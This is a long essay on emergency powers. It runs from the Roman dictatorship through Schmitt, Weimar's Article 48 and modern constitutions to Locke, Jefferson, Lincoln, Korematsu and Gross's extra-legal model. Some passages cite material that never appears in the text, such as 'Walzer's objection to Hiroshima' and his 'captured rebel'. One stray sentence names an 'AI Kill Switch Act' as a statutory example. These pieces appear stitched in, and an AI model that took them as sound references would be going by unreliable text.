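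Livy says Cincinnatus would have resigned sooner but stayed on for the trial of Marcus Volscius, whose testimony had driven Cincinnatus's son into exile. The tribunes had been obstructing the trial, but fear of the dictator stopped them, and Volscius was found guilty and left Rome. So even the model dictator kept his power after finishing his task, and the delay helped his family get revenge. Cincinnatus, or perhaps a relative, held the office again in 439 BC and gave it up after 21 days. In that time his master of the horse killed a man suspected of plotting to become king, an irreversible act that the short term did not prevent.

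Livy wrote more than four centuries after the rescue. Davis (1913), who abridged the story in *How Cincinnatus Saved a Roman Army*, warned that Livy repeated myths and suppressed or coloured evidence that reflected badly on Rome, but also thought that sifting the legends often yields something valuable. Most of the sources are also very late, and the memory of Sulla and Caesar distorted their picture of earlier dictators, as Díaz Fernández (2023) observes in *Mark B. Wilson, Dictator. The Evolution of the Roman Dictatorship*, a review of a recent history of the office. Details such as the plough and the twelve stakes are therefore unreliable. The story is better evidence of how later Romans thought a dictator should behave, an expectation that had practical force in a state without a written constitution.

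### Why the office fell out of use

Rome appointed no dictators for about 120 years after 202 BC, although no law had abolished the office. Its wars now took place overseas and lasted for years, and the Senate found it more useful to extend the commands of experienced generals. Rome could have several such generals at once but normally only one dictator. With them fighting abroad, a consul could more often stay in Rome and hold the elections himself. This explanation comes from Mark Wilson's 2021 study of the office, *Dictator*, as summarised in Michele Bellomo's 2022 review.

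The Senate also became more willing to manage crises itself. Díaz Fernández cites its suppression of the cult of Bacchus in 186 BC, and notes that apparently nobody asked for a dictator even when Spartacus, the leader of a slave revolt, threatened the city.

Velleius Paterculus, a Roman historian quoted in Sententiae Antiquae's *Sulla As Dictator and the Evils of Civil War*, thought that people had come to fear a dictator's power more than the dangers he might save them from. But he was writing after Sulla and may have credited earlier Romans with a fear they learned later. Fear of tyranny also doesn't explain why the Romans stopped appointing dictators to hold elections. Wilson's account covers these dictators as well as those appointed to deal with emergencies.

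The gap began to matter when political violence broke out in Rome. In 133 BC the tribune Tiberius Gracchus was pressing for land reform, and the consul refused to use force against him. A group of senators and their followers killed him instead. In *Civil Wars*, the later historian Appian was astonished that nobody had thought of appointing a dictator.

In 121 BC the Senate passed a new kind of resolution against Tiberius's brother Gaius, urging the consul, Lucius Opimius, to see that the republic came to no harm. Historians call this the "final decree". Opimius and his men killed Gaius, and Opimius put some 3,000 citizens to death without trial. He was later prosecuted and acquitted.

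The decree created no new officer, and it set neither a task with a recognisable end nor an expiry date. It didn't suspend any laws, because the Senate had no authority to do so. It gave a consul political backing for whatever he did next, but he found out only afterwards whether that was enough to protect him. As consul in 63 BC, Cicero relied on the decree to execute supporters of Catiline, a senator who had conspired to overthrow the government. Cicero's enemies later drove him into exile for killing citizens without trial, although the people eventually recalled him.

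In *The Dictatorship*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues that the Romans should have named a dictator against Catiline. He says a dictator could have crushed the conspiracy lawfully, whereas Cicero had to exceed his powers. He thinks Cicero deserved both the honours he received for saving Rome and his punishment for breaking its laws. Rousseau's argument assumes that a dictator could lawfully have executed citizens in the city without appeal, which the case of Papirius leaves in doubt. His criticism of relying on the decree is more convincing, because the decree didn't make clear where Cicero's authority ended.

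### Sulla and Caesar

Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the title in 82 BC, after winning a civil war and taking Rome with his army. One consul was dead and the other had fled, so the Senate chose an interrex, a caretaker who held office for five days and whose only job was to arrange the election of new consuls. Sulla wrote to tell him that Rome needed a dictator. According to Appian, Sulla proposed that the dictator serve for no fixed term, until the city, Italy and the whole government stood on a firm foundation, and said he was willing to take the office himself.

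The people passed the law, but they had little choice. Sulla had recently addressed the Senate while his troops slaughtered about 6,000 prisoners within earshot. The law let him make other laws on his own authority, expel senators and ignore the tribunes. No earlier dictator had been able to do any of these things. He added about 300 men to the Senate and barred tribunes from ever holding another office, so ambitious men avoided the post.

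Sulla gave up the dictatorship and by 79 BC was a private citizen again, walking to the forum with a few friends. Appian could hardly believe that a man responsible for so many deaths would give up such power voluntarily. Wilson treats the resignation as a sign that Sulla was following the old model, and points out that the sources place his proscriptions, the published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill, before he became dictator. Devereaux regards Sulla's dictatorship as a new office with an old name. His view is more convincing, because Sulla could rewrite the rules that were supposed to restrain him, and he alone could decide when the government had its firm foundation. Schmitt (1926), in *Dictatorship*, draws the underlying distinction between restoring a normal state of affairs and creating one.

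Julius Caesar first became dictator in 49 BC, under a law that another magistrate proposed after the consuls had left Rome. He held elections and resigned after eleven days, which looked much like the old custom. In the usual reconstruction, he was made dictator again for a year in late 48, for ten years in 46, and for life in February 44. The evidence for the middle terms is uncertain, and Devereaux presumes that Caesar instead renewed his power every six months. In either case, the renewals had a legal form, and none of them alone made it clear that the Republic was ending.

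Wilson suggests that the Latin *perpetuo* meant "without interruption" and not necessarily "for life", so Caesar might still have resigned. That would have made little difference to anyone who wanted him gone, because the decision would have been his. A group of senators killed him on 15 March 44 BC. Mark Antony, his former master of the horse, then passed a law that abolished the dictatorship and made proposing or accepting the office a capital crime. In *Philippics, 1.4*, Cicero praised the abolition but admitted that dictator "had often been a legitimate title".

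### Whether the office ruined the Republic

Niccolò Machiavelli's argument implies that Antony's law addressed the wrong problem. In the *Discourses on Livy*, written in the 1510s, he answers an unnamed writer who held that the dictatorship had caused Rome's later tyranny. He replies that the danger came from long commands, which let citizens take authority for themselves. Without the title of dictator, such men would have used another, since "it is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces". He develops the point in the chapter *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*.

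He gives three reasons why the earlier dictators were safe. They served briefly, they had no power to change the constitution or weaken the Senate and people, and the Romans of the time were not yet corrupt. He also admires the rule that the consuls chose the dictator, reasoning that they would resent his authority less if they had chosen him themselves.

The history mostly supports Machiavelli. Sulla and Caesar both marched on Rome as generals before either became dictator. In 22 BC Augustus, Caesar's heir, declined the dictatorship and ruled the empire without it. But Machiavelli's claim that properly appointed dictators did only good is too strong. It is also partly true by definition, because he counts only dictators appointed by the regular procedure, which excludes Sulla and Caesar. He also relies heavily on Livy, who liked stories with a moral.

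Machiavelli's best argument for the dictatorship is about precedent. He thinks a republic without a lawful way to act quickly must either keep its laws and perish or break them to survive. If it breaks them for a good purpose, people get used to it, and someone will later break them for a bad one. By his own reasoning, the Senate's final decree was much worse than a dictatorship, because it taught the Romans to excuse lawbreaking by officials who said they were saving the state. Yet he describes the decree as simply giving the dictator's authority to a consul.

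Burden-Strevens, in *The Republican Dictatorship*, finds a different view in Cassius Dio, a historian who wrote under the emperors. Dio connected the Republic's collapse with the failure of its emergency office, including the damage to its reputation. He was a monarchist who believed a republic could survive only if it sometimes had a temporary monarch. He and Machiavelli both thought Rome needed the office, but Dio drew attention to a problem Machiavelli passes over, which is that no one could use the title for its old purpose once Sulla had disgraced it.

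Rousseau held that a dictator "can do anything, except make laws". He also wanted a very short term that nobody could extend, because a crisis soon destroys the state or passes, and after that the dictator is either a tyrant or idle. His main complaint about early Rome was that it appointed dictators too often, including for elections and ceremonies, which risked making people think of the office as an empty title. Nothing in the record suggests that this happened, and the routine appointments may even have helped by getting Romans used to seeing a dictator resign.

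The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter defended emergency rule in modern democracies in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948, reissued 2002), which devotes a chapter to the Roman office before turning to modern governments. His premise, quoted in Ogden's 1949 review in *Book Reviews and Notices*, was that a constitutional state is designed for normal, peaceful conditions and often cannot cope with a great national crisis. He concluded from cases such as the American Civil War and the two world wars that temporary dictatorship had sometimes been indispensable to preserving democracy, and he proposed criteria for judging it.

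The Roman example only partly supports him. Rome gained a great deal from a dictator because it otherwise had no single head of government. Most modern states already have a president or prime minister, and Devereaux thinks the early dictators were, if anything, weaker than most of them. A modern leader who asks for emergency powers already has the unity of command that a dictator provided, and is usually asking for more authority over citizens.

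### Task, calendar and custom

Older accounts give the dictator two limits, the completion of his task and a maximum of six months. Wilson argues that the task was the only real limit. He thinks a six-month rule may have bound the first dictators, but that it probably lapsed once they had set the example of resigning as soon as the work was done. Some later dictators served for longer than six months. Bellomo reports that in the 66 cases for which there is evidence, only one dictator tried to stay in office beyond his mandate.

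One of Wilson's arguments is weak. He reasons that Sulla would not have exceeded six months if a rule had forbidden it, because doing so would have put all his acts as dictator at risk. But the law appointing Sulla expressly set no fixed term, and Sulla had little reason to worry about an old custom when his army had just taken the city.

For most of the office's history the question hardly arose, because an election or a summer's campaign ended well within six months. It matters when a task has no clear end. Everyone could see whether the Aequi had surrendered, but only Sulla could say whether he had finished reforming the Republic. For a task like that, a fixed end date, like a modern sunset clause, at least forces the holder of the power to ask for more time.

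For about 300 years, no dictator named himself, and all but a very few resigned promptly. Díaz Fernández stresses that both practices rested on custom and trust, probably with no statute behind them. Ambition also encouraged dictators to resign, since a man who solved a crisis quickly and gave up power early gained a reputation he could use for the rest of his career. A dictator who wanted to stay would have faced tribunes he could not dismiss. His soldiers were citizens on a short campaign, with farms to return to and little reason to fight their neighbours for him.

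By the time of Sulla and Caesar, soldiers sided with their commanders against the state. Sulla's troops had served under him for more than five years when he marched on Rome in 83 BC, and Caesar's had spent most of a decade with him in Gaul. Both men owed their armies to the long commands that the Senate had come to prefer to dictatorships.

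## Who decides that an emergency exists

When the Aequi trapped a Roman army, the emergency was obvious. Most dangers are less clear, and someone has to judge whether a riot, a bank run or a general strike is serious enough to justify suspending the ordinary law. The German jurist Carl Schmitt (1888–1985) thought that whoever makes this judgment holds the real power in a state. He later worked for the Nazis, but his argument still shapes the debate, even among people who detest him.

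### Schmitt's argument

"Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," Schmitt wrote at the start of *Political Theology* (1922), in George Schwab's translation. In the exception, or state of exception, a government suspends normal law to save the political order.

Schmitt argues that every legal rule assumes a fairly normal situation, in which courts sit and the police obey orders, and that no rule applies to chaos. Nobody can list in advance every danger that might destroy that normal situation, or every measure that might restore it, so a constitution can do little more than name the person who is to act. That person must judge whether things are still normal, and no rule can settle the judgment because no rule fully describes the danger. Schmitt concludes that the person's authority is unlimited and extends to suspending the whole legal order, and he defines the sovereign as whoever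 has that authority.

Schmitt's premise that rules cannot anticipate every emergency is hard to deny. Someone drafting an emergency law in 1920 could foresee a coal strike but not the failure of a computer network. His conclusion is much less secure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* points out that legal systems contain rules about who may decide as well as what to decide. A law can let someone make the final decision on whether an emergency exists without giving that person every other power. For example, a football referee may abandon a match because of a storm, though no rulebook describes every storm, but this does not let him choose the winner.

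Schmitt would reply that such rules work only while people obey them. In a real collapse, he thinks, the sovereign is whoever can suspend the law and restore order, whether or not the constitution recognises him. But then it may be impossible to know beforehand who the sovereign is. Schmitt says that Article 14 of the French Charter, which let the king issue ordinances for the safety of the state, made the monarch sovereign. In July 1830 Charles X used it to restrict the press and change the electoral law. Too few people accepted his decision that an emergency existed. Paris rose against him, and he abdicated within about a week.

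### Commissarial and sovereign dictatorship

Schmitt had drawn a more careful distinction a year earlier, in *Dictatorship* (1921). A commissarial dictatorship is unlimited power granted for a set task in order to restore the existing constitution, and the Roman office is his original example. A sovereign dictatorship uses its power to replace the constitution with a new one, as in France in the 1790s, when revolutionary governments ruled by force in the name of the people while they prepared the ground for a new constitution. A commissarial dictator answers to whoever appointed him, while a sovereign dictator claims to act for the people, who have no procedure for telling him to stop.

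In *Political Theology*, Schmitt drops the commission. The sovereign decides whether there is an emergency, and his authority comes from his ability to make that decision effective. Schmitt did not think the German president was automatically sovereign. According to Schwab, Schmitt classed the president's emergency powers as commissarial, so the president could suspend the constitution but not abolish it. Yet Schmitt also wrote that Article 48, the clause containing those powers, "grants unlimited power", and that only parliament's control over its use kept the president from being sovereign.

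### Article 48 under two presidents

The Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, adopted its constitution in 1919, while armed risings were still going on. Article 48 let the president use the army against any German state that failed in its legal duties. If public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, he could also take the measures necessary to restore them and temporarily suspend seven basic rights: personal liberty, the privacy of the home, the privacy of post and telephone, free expression, assembly, association and property.

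The president needed the cabinet's countersignature and had to inform the parliament, the Reichstag, which could demand that he repeal a measure. The constitution also provided for a law to fill in the details, but the Reichstag never passed one, partly because the second president, Paul von Hindenburg, resisted it (Raithel and Strenge 2000, *Die Reichstagsbrandverordnung*).

Germany's first president, the Social Democrat Friedrich Ebert, governed during attempted coups, political murders and hyperinflation. Morsey (1992), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, counts 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923, and six acts in which the Reichstag temporarily gave the government its power to make laws. Ebert's emergencies at first covered single districts, but in September 1923 he extended one to the whole country and gave executive power to the defence minister.

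The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* credits Ebert with returning his powers after a short time on each occasion. This is a little generous, since the national emergency of 1923 lasted five months and the interior minister then held special powers for another eight. That autumn Ebert also authorised the removal of Saxony's elected government, which included Communists, while Bavaria's defiant right-wing government stayed in office. The Social Democrats left the federal coalition partly over this unequal treatment. Still, Ebert did give up his powers. After the murder of the foreign minister, Walther Rathenau, in 1922, the Reichstag replaced his emergency decree with an ordinary statute within weeks. Raithel and Strenge found that in the calmer years of the later 1920s, presidents used Article 48 only to repeal older decrees.

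Hindenburg, a retired field marshal, used it differently. In July 1930 the chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, could not get his finance measures through the Reichstag, so Hindenburg issued them by decree. The Reichstag voted to repeal them, and Hindenburg dissolved it the same day. Brüning still had no majority after the September election, but he kept governing by decree until Hindenburg dropped him in May 1932, as the teaching text *Die Endphase der Weimarer Republik* recounts.

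According to *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (Schneider, 1953), the Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930. In 1931 it passed 34, while the president issued 42 emergency decrees. In 1932 it passed only five, while the president issued 60 decrees.

David Dyzenhaus (1997) explains in *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar* that the problem was how the president's powers combined. Hindenburg appointed the cabinet that had to countersign his decrees, and he could dissolve the parliament that might repeal them. The constitution let him dissolve it "only once on the same ground", but he could always find another. Once he had dissolved the Reichstag, a cabinet without its confidence could countersign any decree he wanted.

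Inaction also favoured the president, because a decree stayed in force unless a majority voted against it. In one vote reported in the Reichstagsprotokolle, the parliament's official record, motions to repeal a decree failed by 292 votes to 254. The Social Democrats stopped pressing for repeal because they feared something worse than Brüning. Under Britain's 1920 Act, by contrast, regulations lapsed unless Parliament approved them.

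### The removal of the Prussian government

A coalition led by the Social Democrats governed Prussia, which had almost two-thirds of Germany's people. The coalition lost its majority in the April 1932 election but stayed on as a caretaker because the Nazis and Communists, who together had 219 of the 423 seats, would not work with each other. Just before the election, the coalition had also changed the rules so that a new prime minister would need an absolute majority.

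Franz von Papen, who had succeeded Brüning as chancellor, wanted the coalition gone. In June his government lifted a ban on the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force, and then stopped the states from imposing their own bans. Street fighting killed 99 people. On 14 July Hindenburg signed an undated decree that made Papen commissioner for Prussia. Three days later, 17 people died in a battle at Altona, near Hamburg. On 20 July Papen produced the decree, said that Prussia could no longer guarantee public order, and removed its ministers. He used the violence to justify the decree, although Hindenburg had signed it before the worst of the fighting.

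The ministers went to court rather than fight. On 25 July the State Court, which heard disputes between the federal government and the states, refused to block the takeover. In its ruling three months later, it rejected the charge that Prussia had failed in its duties. But it accepted that public order was seriously disturbed, and held that the president could therefore temporarily transfer the ministers' powers to a commissioner. The ministers kept only the right to represent Prussia in dealings with the federal parliament and other states. By then Papen had replaced Prussia's senior officials and police chiefs, and he disregarded the parts of the ruling that went against him.

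Arnold Brecht, who represented Prussia, argued that Papen's government set off the violence by lifting the ban on the SA. Walzer's objection to Hiroshima would apply to Papen too, but the court let the takeover stand.

### Schmitt and the Nazis

Schmitt argued the federal government's side in the Prussian case. He joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and became its most prominent jurist. He defended Hitler's killing of political opponents and campaigned to rid German law of Jewish influence. Dyzenhaus writes that Hans Kelsen, a Jewish colleague at Cologne, had supported Schmitt's appointment there, and that Schmitt took part in the manoeuvres that led to Kelsen's dismissal. Academic rivals forced Schmitt out of his position of influence in 1936, and he never repented of what he had done.

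Some scholars think Schmitt's argument can be separated from this record. Schwab reads his work of 1932 as an attempt to save the republic. In it, Schmitt argued that no constitution aims at its own destruction, and that only parties loyal to the constitution should have an equal chance to win power, which would have excluded the Nazis. Dyzenhaus and the American political theorist William Scheuerman instead see continuity between Schmitt's earlier hostility to liberal law and his later service to the Nazis.

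One can accept Schmitt's premise about rules without his conclusion, and many liberals accept the premise. The conclusion is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people in a divided country disagree about what counts as normal, so a sovereign who decides this has to side with one group and suppress the others. Schmitt's theory gives no reason to object to any particular choice. His own distinction of 1921 could have supplied one, because a commission to restore the constitution does not allow the holder to replace it, but he didn't use it against Hitler.

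### Kelsen, Heller and the courts

Kelsen, who had helped write Austria's constitution, thought that the state and its legal order are the same thing. On this view, an official who acts outside the law is not acting for the state, and the idea of a sovereign above the law is confused. When Schmitt claimed that the president was the guardian of the constitution, Kelsen answered that this made the president the judge in his own case, and that an independent court should guard it instead. *Justifying Injustice*, a study of legal theory in Nazi Germany, treats Kelsen's critique as one of the last forceful theoretical defences of Weimar democracy.

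Schmitt could reply that Kelsen had only moved the sovereign decision from a president to judges. But judges have no army and must wait for someone to bring a case, so it is much less dangerous for them to have the last word. The Prussian case points to a different weakness in Kelsen's theory, which describes what makes a decision legally valid but offers little help when a valid decision is bad. The republic had a court with authority over the dispute, but its ruling came late and conceded the main point.

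Hermann Heller, a Social Democrat who represented his party's Prussian deputies in the case, agreed with Schmitt that a state needs someone who can make final decisions. But he thought this power belonged to the people, acting through their elected representatives and bound by the ethical principles that give law its authority. Dyzenhaus prefers this view because it lets lawyers criticise what a decree does as well as who issued it.

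It still depends on who the judges are. In 1930 Heller himself complained of the "immense expansion in power" that judges had won under the republic, and two years later he had to rely on a court to protect an elected government. Maier (2023), who quotes the complaint in *Legal Counter Revolution*, argues that German courts used their power over property disputes to limit the democratic revolution.

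### Whether law can keep its hold

Dyzenhaus thinks law can restrain even leaders who want to be free of it, because they want to look lawful. He concedes that a ruling against Papen might have had little direct effect, but argues that it would have damaged the appearance of legality that Papen and Hindenburg cared about and made Hitler's takeover look more dubious. Nobody can test this, and Papen's disregard for parts of the actual ruling counts against it. An order in July, before Papen had finished replacing the police chiefs, would have had a better chance of restraining him.

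Scheuerman rejects an earlier step in the argument. In his study of Schmitt, *The End of Law* (1999), he accepts that legal rules are never perfectly precise, but denies that this leaves officials free to do as they like. The history of Article 48 partly supports him. Hindenburg exploited the vaguest limits on his powers, such as the one on dissolving the Reichstag. But officials followed the text where it was exact, and decree after decree suspended the seven listed rights in almost the same words. Precise wording was not enough to prevent abuse, though, because even the Reichstag fire decree of 1933 kept to the list.

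The political theorist Nomi Lazar rejects the sharp line between normal and exceptional that Schmitt's argument depends on. In *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009), she argues that governments weigh order against liberty every day, when they quarantine a patient or police a march, and that an emergency changes the balance without introducing a new morality. Officials therefore remain answerable for what they do. The Weimar figures fit her account well, since rule by decree grew over several years, with no single moment when law stopped. But even if there is no moral line, a country still needs a legal one so that people can tell when the additional powers begin and when they should have ended.

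The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben accepts much of Schmitt's diagnosis but fears the result. *State of Exception* (2003) argues that governments have made the exception a normal way of ruling, which leaves some people exposed to state power without legal protection. One of his examples is the United States' indefinite detention of terrorism suspects after September 2001. Germany in 1932, when there were 12 decrees for every law, seems to fit his description, but the article that allowed those decrees was hardly used in the later 1920s. Agamben's theory has trouble explaining this difference, which came largely from who held the office and whether parliament could form a majority.

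### Declaring, reviewing and extending

An emergency involves at least three decisions: whether to declare it, whether the declaration and the measures are lawful, and whether it should continue. Schmitt's definition has one person making one decision. He knew that liberal constitutions divide these tasks, but thought that this only hid the question of sovereignty. He admired the sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who found it absurd that a prince should need an assembly's consent to suspend a law, because then the prince would rule at some times and the people at others. Many modern constitutions deliberately divide emergency powers in something like this way.

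| Constitution | Who declares | Who reviews | Who extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weimar Germany, Article 48 | The president, with the cabinet's countersignature | The Reichstag, which the president could dissolve | Nobody; a decree lasted until repealed |
| France, Article 16 | The president, after consulting other officials | The Constitutional Council, which gives a public opinion after 30 days if asked, and after 60 days in any case | Nobody; the president decides when to stop |
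| Germany today, state of defence | Normally two-thirds of the votes in the Bundestag, with the upper chamber's consent | The Constitutional Court | Nobody, but the two chambers can end it at any time |
| South Africa, section 37 | The president, under an act of parliament | Any competent court | The National Assembly, after 21 days and then at least every three months |

The usual argument for a single decision-maker is speed, which matters mainly when declaring an emergency. A court can review a measure after it has begun, and an assembly normally has weeks to meet before an emergency needs to be extended.

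Under Article 16 of the French constitution, the president both declares an emergency and decides how long it lasts. Charles de Gaulle invoked it on 23 April 1961, after four generals seized power in Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until 29 September. France's highest administrative court later held that it could not review his decision to invoke them. A 2008 amendment added reviews by the Constitutional Council at 30 and 60 days, but its opinions don't bind the president. Unlike Hindenburg, who could dissolve the Reichstag, the president cannot dissolve the National Assembly while he holds these powers.

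Germany's present constitution contains an unusual answer to Schmitt. If an armed attack begins and the authorities cannot meet in time to declare a state of defence, it legally counts as declared from the moment the attack began. Someone must still establish that an attack took place, but doing so gives nobody unlimited power.

South Africa separates the tasks most fully. The first extension of an emergency needs a majority of the National Assembly, and every later one needs 60 per cent. Governments can avoid such rules by using a different law. In 2020 South Africa's government responded to COVID-19 under a disaster statute that let a minister extend the powers a month at a time without a vote.

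A divided system also needs an assembly whose majority wants the constitution to survive. In July 1932, eleven days after Papen took over Prussia, German voters gave the Nazis and Communists more than half the seats in the Reichstag. The two parties had the votes to repeal any of Hindenburg's decrees, but they could not have agreed on a government to replace his.

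## Whether emergency action should stay inside the law

An official may face a danger that emergency powers do not cover, however carefully the constitution divides them. The official must then either let the harm happen or break the law. *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies*, a survey of the main national traditions, sorts the usual answers into two camps. Legalists want every response to a crisis to have a basis in law, while extralegalists think serious crises call for action outside it.

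### Locke and Jefferson on prerogative

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic defence of acting outside the law in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He defended "prerogative", a ruler's power to act for the public good without a law to authorise it, and sometimes against the law. He argued that legislators cannot foresee everything and may not be sitting when something goes wrong. His example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

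Locke thought that people tacitly accept such acts as long as they serve the public good. If a ruler abuses the power, no judge on earth can settle the dispute, and the people's only remedy is to "appeal to heaven", by which he meant revolt. Revolt is too drastic a response to most abuses. Locke also saw that a good ruler's use of prerogative gives a bad successor a precedent.

Thomas Jefferson wanted people to judge each act after it happened. In 1806 General James Wilkinson arrested men in New Orleans whom he suspected of joining a conspiracy led by the former vice president Aaron Burr, and defied court orders to produce them. When John B. Colvin asked about Wilkinson's conduct, Jefferson replied in September 1810 (*Thomas Jefferson to John B. Colvin*) that obeying the written law is a high duty but not the highest. To lose the country by obeying it too scrupulously would be "absurdly sacrificing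 the end to the means".

One of Jefferson's examples was George Washington's decision to fire cannon at a citizen's house that British troops were holding. In another, hypothetical example, a president could buy Florida with money that Congress had not approved, but a hostile congressman would delay approval until the chance had gone. Jefferson thought the president should buy it, which extended an argument about saving the country to a good bargain within the same letter. An editor's introduction to his *Letter to John B. Colvin* observes that this example no longer seems to be about self-preservation.

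As a safeguard, Jefferson wanted the officer to claim no constitutional right to act, to admit what he had done, and to accept the judgment of Congress or the people. He did this himself when he bought military supplies in 1807, but he was less open about the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, which he believed exceeded the government's constitutional powers. In *Chaos and Rules*, the legal scholar Oren Gross (2003) notes that Jefferson admitted this in a private letter but not in public.

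### Lincoln in 1861

After Confederate forces fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, President Abraham Lincoln called Congress to meet on 4 July. Until then he governed largely on his own authority. He blockaded southern ports, enlarged the army and navy beyond the limits Congress had set, and let private citizens spend Treasury money on military supplies. On 27 April he authorised the army to suspend habeas corpus between Philadelphia and Washington. Under habeas corpus, a court can make a jailer produce a prisoner and justify the detention.

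In May soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer whom they accused of helping to destroy railway bridges. Roger Taney, the chief justice, ordered the commander of Fort McHenry to bring Merryman to court, and the commander refused. In *Ex parte Merryman*, Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, because the clause permitting suspension appears in the part of the Constitution about Congress. He could not enforce the ruling, so he sent it to Lincoln, who did not comply.

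Lincoln answered in his message to Congress on 4 July, asking whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted, and the government itself go to pieces, to avoid violating that one. He then denied violating it, arguing that the Constitution does not say who may suspend habeas corpus and that its framers could not have meant the country to wait for Congress in every rebellion. He was more candid about his military measures, which he said he had taken "whether strictly legal or not" in the belief that Congress would ratify them.

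By 1864 Lincoln was making a larger claim, that otherwise unconstitutional measures might become lawful if they were indispensable to preserving the nation. Gross observes that later presidents have mostly relied on this idea of a power inherent in the office. The idea removes Jefferson's safeguard, because a president who thinks necessity has made an act lawful sees no lawbreaking to confess.

Congress approved the military measures in August 1861. It did not authorise the president to suspend habeas corpus until March 1863, when it also protected officers against lawsuits over arrests made on his orders. This looks like the process Jefferson described, but the vote of 1861 was hardly a free judgment. The war was under way, most members from the seceding states had left, and a refusal would have called into question the army defending the capital.

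### Providing for emergencies in advance

Supporters of the accommodation model think the law should provide for emergencies in advance and govern what officials do in them. In a 2004 article, the political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino distinguished two versions. In the constitutional version, the constitution creates the emergency powers, as Article 48 of Germany's Weimar constitution did. In the statutory version, the legislature delegates them by ordinary law, as Britain's Parliament did in 1920. Ferejohn and Pasquino found that established democracies had come to rely mainly on statutes.

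A statute can be more detailed than a constitution, and a legislature can correct it when it works badly. But a bare majority can also broaden it or make it permanent. Constitutional provisions are harder to change, which protects them from a frightened majority, but their drafters tend to use broad words to cover dangers they cannot foresee. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the constitutional lawyer Ackerman (2004) proposed requiring ever larger majorities to extend an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act is a statutory example, setting out in advance a power to halt AI systems.

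The case for accommodation is essentially Machiavelli's argument that officials who can act quickly within the law will not get used to breaking it. Critics reply, as US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson did in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), that a lawful precedent can be more dangerous than an illegal act.

In 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt authorised the army to exclude people from military areas, and it removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu was convicted for staying in his home area, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. In his dissent, Justice Robert Jackson said it would be unrealistic to insist that the army always keep within the Constitution in wartime. But he wrote that a military order was unlikely to outlast the emergency, whereas a ruling that the order was constitutional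 would approve racial discrimination for all time. He compared that principle to "a loaded weapon" that any official with a plausible claim of urgent need could use.

Later events have only partly borne Jackson out. No American government has since interned citizens by race, and in 2018 the Court called *Korematsu* "gravely wrong the day it was decided". Defenders of accommodation can also argue that the judges were stretching a general constitution to fit a crisis, not applying a careful emergency law passed beforehand. Such a law could forbid detention by race and set an end date. Jackson himself would have freed Korematsu, but he didn't think courts should have tried to stop the army from carrying out the removals.

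### Breaking the law openly

Gross's extra-legal measures model turns Jackson's objection into a procedure. Gross assumes that governments facing a grave danger will do what they think necessary, even if the constitution forbids it. He also thinks that emergency measures tend to become part of ordinary law and outlast the danger. He would therefore leave the law as it is and let officials break it openly in extreme cases.

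Gross illustrates this with a case much like Walzer's captured rebel, in which the police are certain that only torturing a prisoner will reveal where a bomb is. Under his model, the legal ban on torture remains absolute. An officer who breaks it must disclose what happened and why, and the public then decides how to respond.

If people reject the officer's reasons, the officer may have to resign, pay damages or stand trial. If people accept the reasons, a jury can refuse to convict, the executive can grant a pardon, or the legislature can pass an act of indemnity, which protects the officer from legal liability. The victim can still receive compensation in these cases.

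Like Walzer, Gross thinks that an official who was right to act may still deserve punishment, but he would let the public decide whether to punish. Since nobody knows beforehand what the public will decide, Gross expects the risk of punishment to deter officials in all but the gravest cases.

His main historical example is Captain George Little, who seized a Danish ship during hostilities with France in 1799. Congress had authorised the seizure of vessels sailing to French ports, but President John Adams's orders also covered vessels sailing from them, as this one was. The Supreme Court held in 1804 that the president's order could not make the seizure lawful, and Little had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him in 1807. The case shows how a court can condemn an act and a legislature can later forgive the person who did it. But Little was following an order, rather than choosing to break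 the law in an emergency and then confessing, and Adams, who gave the order, paid nothing.

During martial law in New Orleans in 1815, General Andrew Jackson ignored a writ of habeas corpus and imprisoned the judge who had issued it. The judge later fined him $1,000, which Jackson paid with his own money. Congress refunded the fine with interest 29 years later, after he had served two terms as president.

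The model depends on officials confessing, but they have strong reasons not to. Gross himself predicts that the police in his example would either deny the torture or claim it was legal. He wants the risk of punishment to discourage unnecessary lawbreaking, but that risk also encourages officials to hide what they did. The risk may also be smaller than it looks, since he concedes that the US government almost always pays when someone wins damages from a federal official for violating constitutional rights. Officials who know this would face little of the uncertainty that is meant to restrain them.

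The public must also be able to judge an official's action, but voters may lack the secret evidence behind it and may be too frightened or prejudiced to judge fairly. About a month after Roosevelt's 1942 order, Congress made it a crime to disobey the military's restrictions, with almost no debate. A public confession that the removals were illegal would probably have won approval just as easily. Congress did not apologise to the survivors and compensate them until 1988.

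Gross accepts that his procedure sets no firm limit on what people might ratify. He answers with the American judge Learned Hand's remark that no constitution or court can save liberty once it has died in people's hearts. That is a fair reply if a nation has stopped valuing liberty altogether, but a much weaker one if most people still value their own liberty and not that of a minority.

### Keeping every act open to review

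In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), David Dyzenhaus argues that no official act should escape legal review, and he rejects both stretching the law to permit emergency action and acting outside it. He calls an area where officials face no legal control a "black hole". In a "grey hole", they face some review, but it is too weak to affect what they do. He thinks grey holes are worse because they make arbitrary power look lawful.

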